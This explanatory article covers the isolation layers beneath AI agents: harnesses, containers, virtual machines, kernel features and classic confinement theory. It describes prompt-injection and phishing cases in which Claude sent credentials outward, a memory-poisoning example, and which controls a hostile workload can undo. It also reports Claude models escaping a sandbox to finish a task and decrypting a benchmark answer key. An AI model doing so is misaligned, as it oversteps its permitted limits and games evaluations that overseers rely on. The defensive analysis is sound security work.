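# The execution substrate of AI agents: what isolates an agent from everything else

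## What is the execution substrate of an AI agent?

The execution substrate of an AI agent is everything beneath the agent's own software that runs its code: the container or virtual machine, if there is one, the host's operating system, and the physical hardware. An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as answer. It writes commands and programs, a computer runs them, and the output goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. Often nobody reads the code before it runs, and a web page or file the agent read earlier may have influenced what it wrote. The substrate largely determines whether such code can reach the user's documents, a stored password, or another customer's job on the same server.

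Most of this isolation technology is much older than AI agents. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a reference chapter on a conference website, begins its history in July 1968, when IBM gave users of one shared mainframe separate virtual machines. A 1971 paper on the Multics operating system described graded levels of privilege. In 2000, the FreeBSD operating system added "jails", which resemble today's containers. In 2018, Amazon announced Firecracker, which runs short cloud jobs in small virtual machines.

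### From the model's text to a running process

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, starts from the formula "An agent is a model plus a harness". The harness is the program that passes text to and from the model and carries out the model's tool calls. A tool call is a request in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and its arguments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a simple example from OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI. To read a project's README file, the model outputs a tool call that specifies the shell tool, the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in.

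At this point the server that holds the model's weights, usually in a vendor's data centre, has only produced text, and nothing has touched any file. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026) write in *From model to agent* that a model that "uses a tool" only proposes a call and cannot execute it. The harness has to read the proposal, check it against its permission rules, perhaps ask the user, and then start something that will run the command. In Codex CLI, this happens on the user's machine. In the hosted service that Xu and colleagues describe, OpenAI's servers forward the command to a container and stream the output back.

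The agent's commands go to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell runs as a process, which is a running program with its own private memory. To run `cat` on Linux, the shell first calls `fork` to make a child copy of itself with separate memory, and then `execve` replaces the program inside the child with `cat`. AI Engineer lists the user's identity, the environment variables and any open files not marked for closing among the things that survive the replacement. So if the harness started the shell with a password in its environment, `cat` normally has the password too, and so does every program the agent writes and starts afterwards. The workload is all the code that runs inside one isolated environment, including what the agent writes and executes there.

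`cat` still cannot read the disk itself, because the processor runs it in user mode, where the hardware blocks direct access to devices and to other programs' memory. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, a higher privilege level with full access to the machine. To do anything that requires kernel mode, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Arpaci-Dusseau's *Mechanism*, a textbook chapter, explains how this can be safe. A special instruction, the trap, raises the privilege level and jumps into the kernel in a single step, and it can jump only to addresses in a table set up by the operating system. The program can therefore choose which service to request, but not where the kernel starts executing. The kernel then checks whether the user may read the file, copies the contents into the memory of `cat`, and returns to user mode.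 Most operating systems offer a few hundred system calls, and almost everything a process does outside its own memory goes through one of them.

If all this happens in a virtual machine, the kernel that handled the request is a guest kernel. The guest is the system inside the virtual machine, and the host is the machine that runs it. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, emulates the guest's disk. The hypervisor, privileged software that uses the processor's virtualization features, isolates guests from one another. Ordinary computation in the guest runs directly on the processor. When the guest kernel needs a block from its disk, the processor stops running the guest, the host fetches the data, and the guest resumes. Reading the README therefore involves a request to the guest kernel and, within it, a request from the guest kernel to the host.

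The processor is the lowest layer. It enforces the privilege levels, the separation between guest and host, and the tables that assign memory to each program or guest. The result then passes back up through the layers to the harness, which appends the file's contents to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user without making another tool call.

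This agent's commands cannot read the host owner's mail only if certain components along the path work correctly. Together, those components make up the trusted computing base. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it as the totality of protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that enforce a security policy. "Trusted" here means relied upon, not necessarily trustworthy. For a bare process, the TCB includes the kernel, the firmware and the processor. A container adds the software that sets it up. A virtual machine adds the monitor and the hypervisor, but its TCB can exclude the guest kernel, since the host should stay safe even if the guest kernel is compromised.

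### A test for what belongs to it

A component belongs to the execution substrate if the workload runs on it and cannot, by design, rewrite it.

"Runs on" excludes anything the workload only connects to, such as a database, a web service or the model itself. "Cannot rewrite" excludes most of what is inside the environment, such as a Python interpreter in a container. The agent's scripts run on the interpreter, but they can usually replace it. An administrator can put it on a read-only disk, but this gives limited protection because the running copy is in the workload's own memory and the workload can normally start another program. The same applies to the shell, the installed packages and the other files in a container image. In a container, the substrate is the kernel and the software that configured it.

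The definition includes the words "by design" so that a bug doesn't change what counts as part of the substrate. AI Engineer describes a 2024 defect in runc, a program that starts containers, which could leave a process in a container with access to the host's files. Because runc was designed to prevent that access, it remained part of the substrate despite the bug.

Whether the guest kernel is part of the substrate depends on the workload's rights. A workload with ordinary user rights cannot alter the kernel, so the kernel counts as part of the substrate. A workload with administrator rights inside the guest can usually load its own code into the kernel, and then the substrate begins one level down, at the virtual machine boundary. Two agents on identical machines can therefore have different substrates if their rights differ. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a sandbox for coding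 agents on Macs, assumes that the agent is hostile and fully privileged inside its virtual machine, and that seems prudent.

| Stratum | What it provides | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Container environment | A restricted view of files, processes and network, and limits on memory and processor time, all of which a shared kernel enforces | Whoever administers that kernel and the container software: a platform operator, or a developer on their own machine |
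| Virtual machine boundary | A separate kernel for the guest, imitated devices, and memory that the guest cannot reach beyond | Whoever runs the host: usually a cloud provider, on a laptop its owner |
| Hardware | The privilege levels, memory protection and virtualization features that both strata above rely on | The manufacturer, who fixes the design and supplies much of the firmware, and the machine's owner, who chooses settings and has physical custody |

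The host's operating system has no row of its own. It enforces the container's view when there is no virtual machine and supports the virtual machine boundary when there is one. Many deployments skip a row, and some products fall between two. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container platform Kubernetes, considers an ordinary container too weak for agents that execute generated code, because a single vulnerability in the shared kernel is enough for an escape. It names Kata Containers and gVisor as alternatives. Kata Containers gives each group of containers a small virtual machine, so it has all three rows. gVisor places a substitute kernel, which runs as an ordinary user-mode program, between the container and the host's kernel, so it falls between the top and middle rows.

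### A term without a settled definition

Nobody has standardised the phrase, and some writers use it for nearly the opposite of what the test picks out.

Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026) use the term most broadly, in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*. Their "4C framework" sorts the risks of agents under Core, Connection, Cognition and Compliance, and they trace Core threats to vulnerabilities in the agent's "execution substrate and supporting infrastructure". They do not define the boundary between the two. The Core layer includes the agent's runtime, stored memory, tools, data pipelines and permissions, so it groups sandbox escapes with memory poisoning. In their example of memory poisoning, a team of agents handles security incidents, and an attacker plants a false note in an agent's memory saying that a certain machine "is already isolated". The agents then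 keep suppressing valid alarms.

A flawless virtual machine would not have stopped that note, which arrived by a permitted route and changed what the agent concluded. The grouping suits their purpose, which is to separate technical faults from trouble between agents, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to know how strong a particular isolation barrier is.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, offer a formal definition. At time *t*, the execution substrate is the triple

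$$\mathcal{E}_t = (R_t, H_t, D_t)$$

where *R* is the language model or other reasoner, *H* the harness, and *D* the host device with its service manager and available capabilities. Their question is what has to stay the same for an agent to count as the same agent after it moves to another machine. They answer that its identity, memory and code must persist, and they call the replaceable rest its execution substrate. The harness therefore belongs to the substrate on their definition and fails the test above. This is less a disagreement than two questions sharing a word. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) goes further and calls the harness itself the "runtime substrate", while *Substrate-Aware AI Agents* (2026) is about memory, time limits and software versions as facts an agent should plan around, with no security boundary in view.

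Narrower uses come closer. *Quine* (2026) makes the operating system the substrate: each agent is an ordinary process, with a process number from the kernel, and it ends when the process exits. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) applies the term to sandboxed environments of several types, from coding sandboxes to small virtual machines. David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, write that Docker, the best-known container software, is the only "isolation substrate" of their system. The trouble with stopping there is that a container has no kernel of its own, so this usage leaves out the very component that does the isolating. (They also describe the container as a virtual machine, which it is not.)

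"Kernel" has also become an imprecise term. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that products for running agents often borrow operating-system terms, and cites one marketed as "The Linux of AI Agents" although its open-source runtime is a library inside the application's own process, with no kernel-level enforcement.

### Substrate, sandbox and harness

A sandbox consists of an isolation boundary, a policy on what may cross it, and rules on how long the environment lasts. The boundary is the interface at which a mechanism outside the workload's control determines what the workload can read, change or signal. The substrate supplies that mechanism, and the policy can change without changing the substrate. For instance, Xu and colleagues send all outbound traffic from OpenAI's hosted containers through a proxy with a list of allowed destinations, and adding a destination creates a different sandbox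 on the same substrate. The sandbox's lifetime can also change without changing the substrate. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a fresh sandbox for every session, because one that persists across users can carry contamination from one user to the next, and following that advice requires no change to the kernel or hardware.

Harness and substrate are easier to confuse, partly because the literature on harnesses treats isolation as part of the harness. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, list sandboxing among the dimensions of harness design, and Barbaste and colleagues place it in the harness's safety subsystem. Both are right that the harness often chooses and configures a sandbox, but something outside the harness enforces it. When Codex restricts a shell command, for example, the harness specifies the restriction and the operating system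 applies it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) separates the two by describing the harness as the layer that mediates between the model and the execution environment.

### Hard cases

Anthropic has tried the harness on both sides of the boundary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design in which one container held the harness, the session log and the code that the model Claude wrote, with credentials alongside. A prompt injection, meaning planted text that redirects a model, had only to persuade Claude to read its own environment. The engineers then moved the harness out. It now calls the container as it would any other tool, passing a name and an input and getting a string back. The harness fails the test in both designs, for different reasons: inside the container the workload could rewrite it, and outside the workload does not run on it. (It has a substrate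 of its own there.)

The move did change the trusted computing base. The credentials now sit in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when a tool needs them. The workload doesn't run on that proxy, but the credentials stay secret only if the proxy works correctly. The harness receives only a string, so it cannot distinguish a container from a phone or (Anthropic's example) a Pokémon emulator, and inspecting the agent's own software does not show how good the isolation is.

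An agent's model usually runs separately from its tools. In many systems, according to *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), the reasoning runs through a remote service while the tools run locally in separate runtimes. Such an agent has two substrates, and isolating the tools does not protect the model's weights. The model and tools share a kernel and processor only when they run on the same computer. Isolation also depends on how many requests share a tool's container. In the paper's comparison, a terminal task gets its own container, while one web search container serves several requests at once, which isolates them from the host but not from each other.

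A WebAssembly or JavaScript runtime is the borderline case. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format for programs. Its runtime checks the code, confines its memory accesses to an assigned block, and lets it call only the outside functions that the surrounding program has linked to it. Such a runtime passes the test because, unlike the Python interpreter, it is designed to give the workload no way to alter it or to start another program unless the host provides one. Yet the workload and runtime can share a process in user mode, with no change of privilege level between them. A University of Washington lecture includes the question of whether a machine would still need hardware memory protection if every program came from a perfect language and compiler. In principle, it arguably would not, but real runtimes have defects, and a workload that exploits one may gain whatever powers the surrounding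 process holds.

Prasakis puts language runtimes in a separate class from shared kernels and separate kernels, which seems right. They are an optional layer on top of the three strata, and they still depend on the security of everything below them. Product names don't reliably show which class a system belongs to. Rivet's *Security Model*, which documents a system still in beta, uses "VM" for an isolate in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, which has no guest kernel or hypervisor. Rivet makes customers responsible for hardening the host process.

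Remote tool servers are not part of an agent's substrate, because the agent's workload does not run on them. A request to one is egress, traffic that leaves the isolated environment. If a server executes code that the agent sends it, that code is a second workload with a second substrate, which may be far weaker. Even a tool server on the same machine as the agent can be outside the sandbox. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, have to enforce their own limits, and some of those servers run outside the sandbox on the user's own laptop.

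Running an agent directly in a terminal, without a sandbox, appears to be common. Fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey used a sandbox, though he recruited through his own contacts, a start-up community and his university, and treats the figure as anecdotal. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of thirteen open-source coding agents, found that five rely on Docker containers and the rest follow no agreed standard. For an agent with no sandbox, the top two rows of the table are empty, and the substrate is the kernel and the hardware. The agent runs under its owner's account, so the kernel keeps it out of other people's accounts on the machine but lets it open the owner's mail, keys and browser data, as well as the harness's own settings file. If the owner can become administrator without typing a password, so can the agent, and it can then change the kernel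 too. In that case, only the hardware and any firmware it protects pass the test.

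## Why does the layer beneath the agent determine how isolated it is?

An agent with no sandbox can usually delete a rule from its harness's settings file, and the harness then works as before, minus the rule. The case for placing isolation in the substrate generalises from this. Whoever controls the layer that enforces a control can undo the control. An agent that runs arbitrary code may come to control everything at its own privilege level. An owner can therefore rely only on controls that something outside that level enforces. ("Privilege level" here covers the rights of a user account as well as the processor's modes.)

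The argument is good, but each step needs a qualification, and it establishes a narrower claim than "the substrate decides how isolated an agent is".

### Undoing a control from below

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The new danger was a user with a legitimate account who writes hostile programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, concluded that commercial systems could not withstand such a user. One of its examples was a database query system on an ordinary Honeywell machine, which could be secure if it checked every reference to the data and gave its users no way to write programs. But those checks ran on top of the manufacturer's operating system, so a trap door hidden there could suspend all of them, however carefully the query system was designed.

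This premise is weakest where a control has already taken effect. An agent that takes over the environment won't find a password that was never put there, and a log entry that has already reached another machine stays there. Some processors also encrypt a guest's memory to protect it from the host that runs it, which is meant to make the premise false for one kind of control.

### Taking over a privilege level

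The claim that an agent may come to control its own level assumes that the agent can run arbitrary code. Anderson's query users could not program, so they had little means of taking control. An agent whose only tool looks up the weather is in much the same position. An agent with a shell is in a different position, because operating systems protect users from each other far better than they protect one user's programs from each other. Programs running under the same account can normally rewrite each other's files and stop each other's processes.

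Many agents enforce their rules at this level. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four assistants in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works with its user's files, mail and calendar and can install third-party extensions. In all four, file access control ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. This was true even of IronClaw, which makes security a design goal, and NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a protective runtime. The agents' written security guidance was weaker still, since only the model applies it and later text can override it. The paper compares the agent's runtime to a kernel and the model to an untrusted user, but nothing protects the runtime from code under the same account the way the processor protects a real kernel from its users.

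The uncertain part of this claim is "may come to control", since most agents, most of the time, presumably don't. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, mentions Claude models that "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and cases in which a model recognised the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It gives no rates, so these cases show only that the behaviour occurs. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* makes no estimate either. Its threat model assumes that after a successful prompt injection the attacker chooses all of the agent's later tool calls and their arguments. This is a reasonable basis for design, though a poor prediction of an ordinary day, because the designer can't control when an injection arrives.

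A control does not always need a higher privilege level than the code it confines. WebAssembly runtimes, for example, confine code without changing the processor mode. A Linux process that installs a filter on its own system calls and cannot remove it is a weaker example, because the kernel holds the filter and enforces it from outside the process. The privilege level where a workload starts can also be misleading, because a workload that exploits a kernel flaw gains the kernel's rights. The level that matters is therefore the highest one the workload could reach, which may be well above the one where it starts.

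### Outside, and usually underneath

The conclusion follows from the two premises if "rely on" means "expect to hold against a hostile workload". But the outside enforcer need not be the substrate. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a rule that forbids agents to scale an application down to zero copies. The rule is set on the Kubernetes API server, the service through which all changes to a cluster pass, and it holds even if the agent bypasses its gateway and calls the server directly with a stolen token. Like a remote tool server, the API server is not part of the agent's substrate.

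But a server can refuse only the requests that reach it. It cannot stop a workload from reading another workload's memory, opening a file on the same disk or sending data to another server. Only a layer beneath the workload, between it and the machine, can block those actions.

Position alone is not enough either. Anderson's answer to the hostile programmer was the reference monitor, a concept in which a mechanism checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what its user may do. He pictured the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "execute" in the cells. He set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

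- Nobody must be able to tamper with it.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

He then applied them to GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware used a bounds register to keep each user's program inside its own memory area, but most of GCOS ran in a supervisor state that suspended the bounds check, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. Even if GCOS itself counted as the mechanism, it was far too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. It was not safe from tampering either, since several teams had already broken in.

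Today's large general-purpose kernels fail the size requirement by a much wider margin, which is the main reason to hesitate over the word "rely". A control beneath the agent can still have a flaw that nobody has found, and testing does not rule this out. Anderson pointed out that if hired attackers fail to break a system, its security is still unknown, though he knew of no such team that had failed. His principles also assume working hardware, physical security and correct identification of users.

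### Confining a program that nobody trusts

Anderson's monitor decides what a program may access, but a program that is allowed to read data can still pass it on. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to prevent that. In his example, a customer gives data to a service that someone else wrote and wants to be sure that the service cannot send the data to the service's owner. Lampson observes that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program.

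Lampson's first rule is total isolation, which means a confined program can't call any other program. This is enough to confine a program, but it is impractical because it forbids calls to the supervisor, his word for the operating system, and almost no program can work without those. He replaces it with a rule that any program the confined program calls must be either trusted or confined itself. The supervisor can't be confined, so the user has to trust it. Every attempt to confine an untrusted program therefore depends on some component that the user must trust and can't confine. A stronger substrate can make that component smaller or better tested, but it can't remove it.

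A service can leak a customer's data even under a trusted supervisor. It might write the data to a file that the service's owner can read later. It might hide a few bits in the bill, which the owner must see to be paid. It might also use a covert channel, such as varying its load on the machine. Lampson proposed that the customer determine what goes into the bill and the load, and that the supervisor enforce this, though he admitted that the overhead might be high.

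### Keeping control of the whole machine

A virtual machine gives a workload what looks like an entire computer, including the privileged instructions that normally control one. *Formal Requirements for Virtualizable Third Generation Architectures* (Popek and Goldberg, 1974) sets out when this is possible without losing control of the real machine. Its "virtual machine monitor" covers what people now divide between the hypervisor and the monitor. The monitor must run programs essentially as they would run on the bare machine, let most instructions run directly on the processor, and keep complete control of the resources. Resource control means that a program in the virtual machine can't reach any resource the monitor hasn't allocated to it, and that the monitor can take back what it has allocated.

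Whether a monitor can meet the conditions depends on the processor. Call an instruction *sensitive* if it can change the machine's resources or mode, or if its effect depends on them. Call it *privileged* if it traps, handing control to the privileged software, whenever a program runs it in user mode. With *S* for the set of sensitive instructions and *P* for the privileged ones, Popek and Goldberg proved that a monitor is possible if

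$$S \subseteq P$$

The monitor runs the whole guest, including its kernel, in user mode. Each time the guest tries to change its share of the machine, the processor traps to the monitor, which determines what happens. The hardware therefore gives the monitor Anderson's "always invoked" property without the guest's cooperation. Later processors provide a dedicated guest mode for this purpose. This design also explains why administrator rights inside a guest give so little power outside it. The guest's kernel grants those rights, and the real machine does not recognise them.

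### Six ordinary controls

The table applies the argument to common agent controls. It covers the case where the harness runs in the same virtual machine as the agent's tools, and the workload has gained administrator access there and can load its own code into the guest kernel.

| Control | Who enforces it | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the standing instructions to the model | The model, so far as it follows them | No. Running code never consults it, and the workload can edit the file that holds it |
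| Approval dialog | The harness, which asks, and the user, who answers | No. The workload can start programs without going through the harness |
| Harness rule, such as a list of forbidden commands | The harness | No. The workload can rewrite the rule or bypass the harness |
| File permission inside the guest | The guest kernel | No. An administrator can override it |
| System-call filter inside the guest | The guest kernel | No. Code in the guest kernel can disable it |
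| Rule on the host's network interface | The host's kernel | Yes, unless the workload also escapes from the virtual machine |

Whether a control still holds after an agent becomes administrator depends on where the control is enforced, and its name is a poor guide to that. In a container, the host's kernel applies the system-call filter, so becoming administrator inside the container does not by itself remove it. A file permission that blocks writing also holds if the host itself shares the folder as read-only and refuses the write.

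Moving the harness out of the virtual machine stops the workload from rewriting the approval dialog and the harness rule. Both still govern only the next tool call, so if a user approves a test script, neither control covers what the script does once it is running. In Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, two of the six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent had administrator rights in the guest.

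The table sets a demanding test, so a control marked "no" may still stop an honest mistake or slow an attacker down. But an owner who wants to know how bad things can get should count only the controls marked "yes".

### Controls above the substrate in practice

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. These permission requests are a control above the substrate. Anthropic reports that users approved roughly 93% of them, and that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each.

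The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful user would approve those too. The approval rate for harmful requests would be more informative, but Anthropic does not give it. The dialog that asks whether the user trusts a folder had a clearer fault. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed a project's files before the user had consented. In the most direct case, a setting inside the project caused an attacker's command to run at startup. The dialog failed Anderson's second requirement because the system did not always invoke the check, so the user's diligence made no difference.

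In a phishing exercise in February 2026, a researcher inside Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. The prompt included routine setup steps and an instruction for Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic then tried the same prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

Anthropic's model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same with that script. In its view, the only defence that works in such a case is in the environment, either a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach or an egress control that blocks the transmission whatever its purpose. The 24 of 25 result measures how reliably one well-made prompt worked and is little evidence of how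 often phishing in general succeeds.

Other figures from Anthropic are much more favorable. On a prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and about 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. Claude Code's automatic approval mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, stops about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for. These defenses reduce risk, but an attacker who can easily retry benefits from any failure rate above zero.

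A boundary can also make the controls above it work better. After Anthropic added a sandbox that the operating system enforces, Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often, which presumably let users give more attention to the remaining requests.

### Why a proof needs isolation as an assumption

Some controls above the substrate don't depend on anyone's attention or on the model's good behaviour. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes one of the strongest available. Two parties write their agreement as a formal contract, which might, for example, allow an agent to commit at most €2,000 to a trip. Each time the agent calls a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps to the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct.

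The central part of what the agent must prove is

$$\forall s'.\; D_T(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')$$

Here *s* is the recorded state before the call, *i* is the input to tool *T*, *D* is a model of the states *s′* that the call could lead to, and *C* holds for states that comply with the contract. The condition requires every outcome the model allows to comply. Since the agent may not see the whole state, it must prove this for every state that fits what it can see. It must also show that the model covers the call, because otherwise the condition would hold trivially.

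The resulting guarantee covers every agent, hostile ones included, and it rests on seven assumptions. One of them is isolation: the agent affects the world only through calls that the Airlock has selected. To see why, suppose the ledger shows €900 committed and the agent has got hold of the card details. It spends another €1,500 directly. Real spending is now €2,400, and no proof was wrong, because no tool call took place. Ciliberto and colleagues work through what can happen next:

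- If the ledger doesn't change, it still complies with the contract and no longer describes the world.
- If the ledger changes in a way that the tool's model left out, the model is wrong, and so is any proof built on it.
- If the model is widened to allow for such changes, the agent can no longer prove that its calls are safe. Where this affects every call, the Airlock refuses all of them, and the system is of no use for the task.

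With isolation the difficulty goes away. Write *E* for everything that can happen to the world and the records while tool *T* runs, with a superscript *α* when agent *α* is present and a dot when none of the agent's processes is running. Isolation gives

$$\hat{E}_T^{\alpha} \subseteq \hat{E}_T^{\bullet}$$

The agent adds no new possibilities, so the designers can study each tool once and reuse the result for any agent. According to Ciliberto and colleagues, the usual way to ensure this is to run the agent in a container or small virtual machine with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network route except perhaps to its model provider. The Airlock's checker needs the same protection, because even a correct proof checker is no help if the agent can overwrite its verdict.

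They call isolation sufficient but not necessary. An agent may keep direct access to a service if the models cover everything the agent could do there and every outcome is acceptable. Even then, something other than the agent has to limit what it can do there.

### The substrate cannot judge the task

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) objects that a shell inside a container can still run the wrong command. More isolation would not prevent this, because containers and virtual machines do not check whether an action suits the task. Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy a project folder and it deletes configuration files that the developer meant to keep. The folder was inside the boundary, the agent had permission to delete files, and every layer of the substrate worked correctly.

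The objection is correct, and Lampson had already conceded a version of it. He noted that a perfectly confined service may still fail to do what it advertises, and he saw no general technical solution except certifying the program. Controls that take account of the task are necessary, and they have to sit in a higher layer, where information about the task is available.

AgentWall, one such control, intercepts an agent's proposed actions and checks them against written rules that allow the action, deny it or refer it to the user. In Aravind's own test, it made the expected decision on 13 of 14 tool calls. The other was a deletion, which it blocked instead of referring to the user. A script submitted the calls, with no agent or attacker involved, so the test shows mainly that the rules match the patterns they were written for. Matching patterns also falls short of understanding a task, because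 when an agent writes a program and then asks to run it, a rule that checks the command has little more than the program's name to match.

Aravind presents AgentWall as a complement to containers and virtual machines, and excludes kernel-level attacks from its threat model. This division of labour seems right because a task-aware control only filters the actions the substrate permits. If it allows a harmful action, or an attacker bypasses it, the damage can extend to everything the substrate permits, but no further.

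### Policy sets the isolation, within a limit

Another fair objection is that isolation depends on policy as much as mechanism. A virtual machine with the owner's whole home folder attached and an open network connection protects very little of what the owner cares about. Anderson's monitor would enforce a badly chosen matrix as strictly as a good one. A policy can also let commands bypass a sound mechanism. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command run without it. Data can also leave through a service that the policy permits.

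So the substrate does not fix how isolated a given agent is. A plain container with no network and no secrets inside may well be safer than a virtual machine full of passwords. What the substrate does fix can be put in one line. Let *R*(*m*, *p*) be everything that a hostile workload could bring about under mechanism *m* and policy *p*. Let *A*(*p*) be what the policy allows, and *U*(*m*) what the mechanism cannot prevent in any configuration. Then

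$$R(m,p) \supseteq A(p) \cup U(m)$$

A stricter policy shrinks *A*(*p*) but leaves *U*(*m*) unchanged, so no policy can enforce a prohibition on anything in *U*(*m*), wherever the prohibition is written. Suppose an operator wants to be certain that a single flaw in the host's kernel will never expose one customer's agent to another's. If both agents run in containers on that kernel, no setting can guarantee this. Settings can only reduce how much of the kernel each agent can reach, and therefore the chance that the flaw is in the reachable part.

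## What does a container isolate, and what does it share?

A Linux container is a set of ordinary processes that container software starts and restricts with several separate kernel features. These features limit what the processes can see, how much of the machine they can use, which administrator powers they hold and which system calls they can make. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, which enforces these limits.

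### How Linux builds a container

Before an agent's shell starts in a new container, a program such as runc requests a set of namespaces from the kernel. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own copy of it. Changes to the resource are visible to those processes but not to processes outside the namespace. Linux has eight types of namespace.

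| Namespace | What the processes inside have to themselves |
|---|---|
| Mount | The arrangement of folders and attached disks |
| PID | Process numbers |
| Network | Network devices, ports and the software that handles traffic |
| User | User and group numbers |
| IPC | Some of the channels through which processes exchange messages |
| UTS | The machine's name |
| Cgroup | The top of the control group hierarchy |
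| Time | Two clocks that count elapsed time |

The mount namespace provides most of the isolation in this example. The container software attaches the container image's files as the root of a new folder tree, so `cat` has no path to the owner's mail. The PID namespace similarly prevents the agent from stopping the host's programs, because those programs have no process IDs inside the container.

Some resources have no namespace, including the calendar clock and the drivers and other modules in the running kernel. A container that has the host's permission to set the clock can therefore change the time for the whole machine.

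Namespaces don't limit how much of a resource a container uses, so it could still use up all the machine's memory. Control groups prevent this by having the kernel track what a group of processes uses and enforce a limit. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for people who run Claude Code, gives an example that limits a container to 2 GB of memory, two processors' worth of computing time and 100 processes. The process limit keeps a program from freezing the machine by endlessly starting copies of itself.

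Container software can also limit administrator rights. Unix systems traditionally let the administrator, user number 0, bypass every permission check. Linux now splits this power into capabilities, and the manual page *capabilities(7)* lists 41 of them. One lets a process change network settings, another lets it load kernel modules, and another lets it restart the machine. A container can run as user 0 with few or none of these capabilities.

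The division is uneven, though, because so many operations require the capability `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` that the manual page says it could plausibly be called "the new root". It lets a process attach file systems and change the rules on which devices a control group may use. In some circumstances it also lets a process suspend another process's system-call filter. An operator who grants it to make one program work also gives the workload a way to loosen several other restrictions.

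A process that gives up a capability normally can't get it back, except by running a program file that carries extra rights of its own. Anthropic's example therefore drops all capabilities and also sets the `no-new-privileges` option, which stops processes from gaining rights this way.

User namespaces can both strengthen and weaken isolation. They let an operator map the container's administrator to an ordinary user on the host, which limits the damage if the workload escapes, but Docker does this only if configured to. They also let any process on a standard Linux system create a namespace in which it holds every capability. Those capabilities don't extend to the rest of the machine, but they let the process use kernel code otherwise available only to administrators, and that code may contain flaws.

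### Filtering requests to the kernel

Seccomp lets a process install a filter on its own system calls. The filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of each call. It receives the call's number and arguments and returns an action for the kernel to take, such as allowing the call, returning an error or killing the process. If several filters apply, the kernel takes the strictest action. Child processes inherit the filters, so the container software can install one just before it starts the agent's shell, and it will apply to everything the agent runs.

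The filter can check only the argument values of a system call. To open a file, a program passes the kernel the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored at that address. It can block opening files for writing, for example, but it can't distinguish `README.md` from a password file. This restriction is deliberate, because another thread could change the name between the filter's check and the kernel's use of it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

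System call filters work best when someone knows in advance which calls a program needs. Docker's default filter has to suit almost any program, and by Anthropic's count it blocks about 44 of the few hundred system calls. A coding agent is close to the worst case for a stricter filter because it may install and run any package, so nobody can list in advance the calls it will need.

Landlock can restrict access to specific files, which seccomp can't do because it can't tell them apart. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes how a process without administrator rights can list the folders that it and its children may read, write or execute, and the network ports they may use. Once the list is in force, the process can add restrictions but never remove them. Recent versions can also limit which capabilities and new namespaces a process may use, which addresses the problem with user namespaces.

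Landlock's network rules apply to ports, not hosts, so they can permit web traffic in general but can't restrict it to one website. Older kernels lack the newer rules, and Salaün recommends that programs apply whatever rules the running kernel supports. That is sensible for software that has to run everywhere, but the same agent can have a weaker sandbox on an older kernel, possibly without its owner noticing.

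### One kernel for every container

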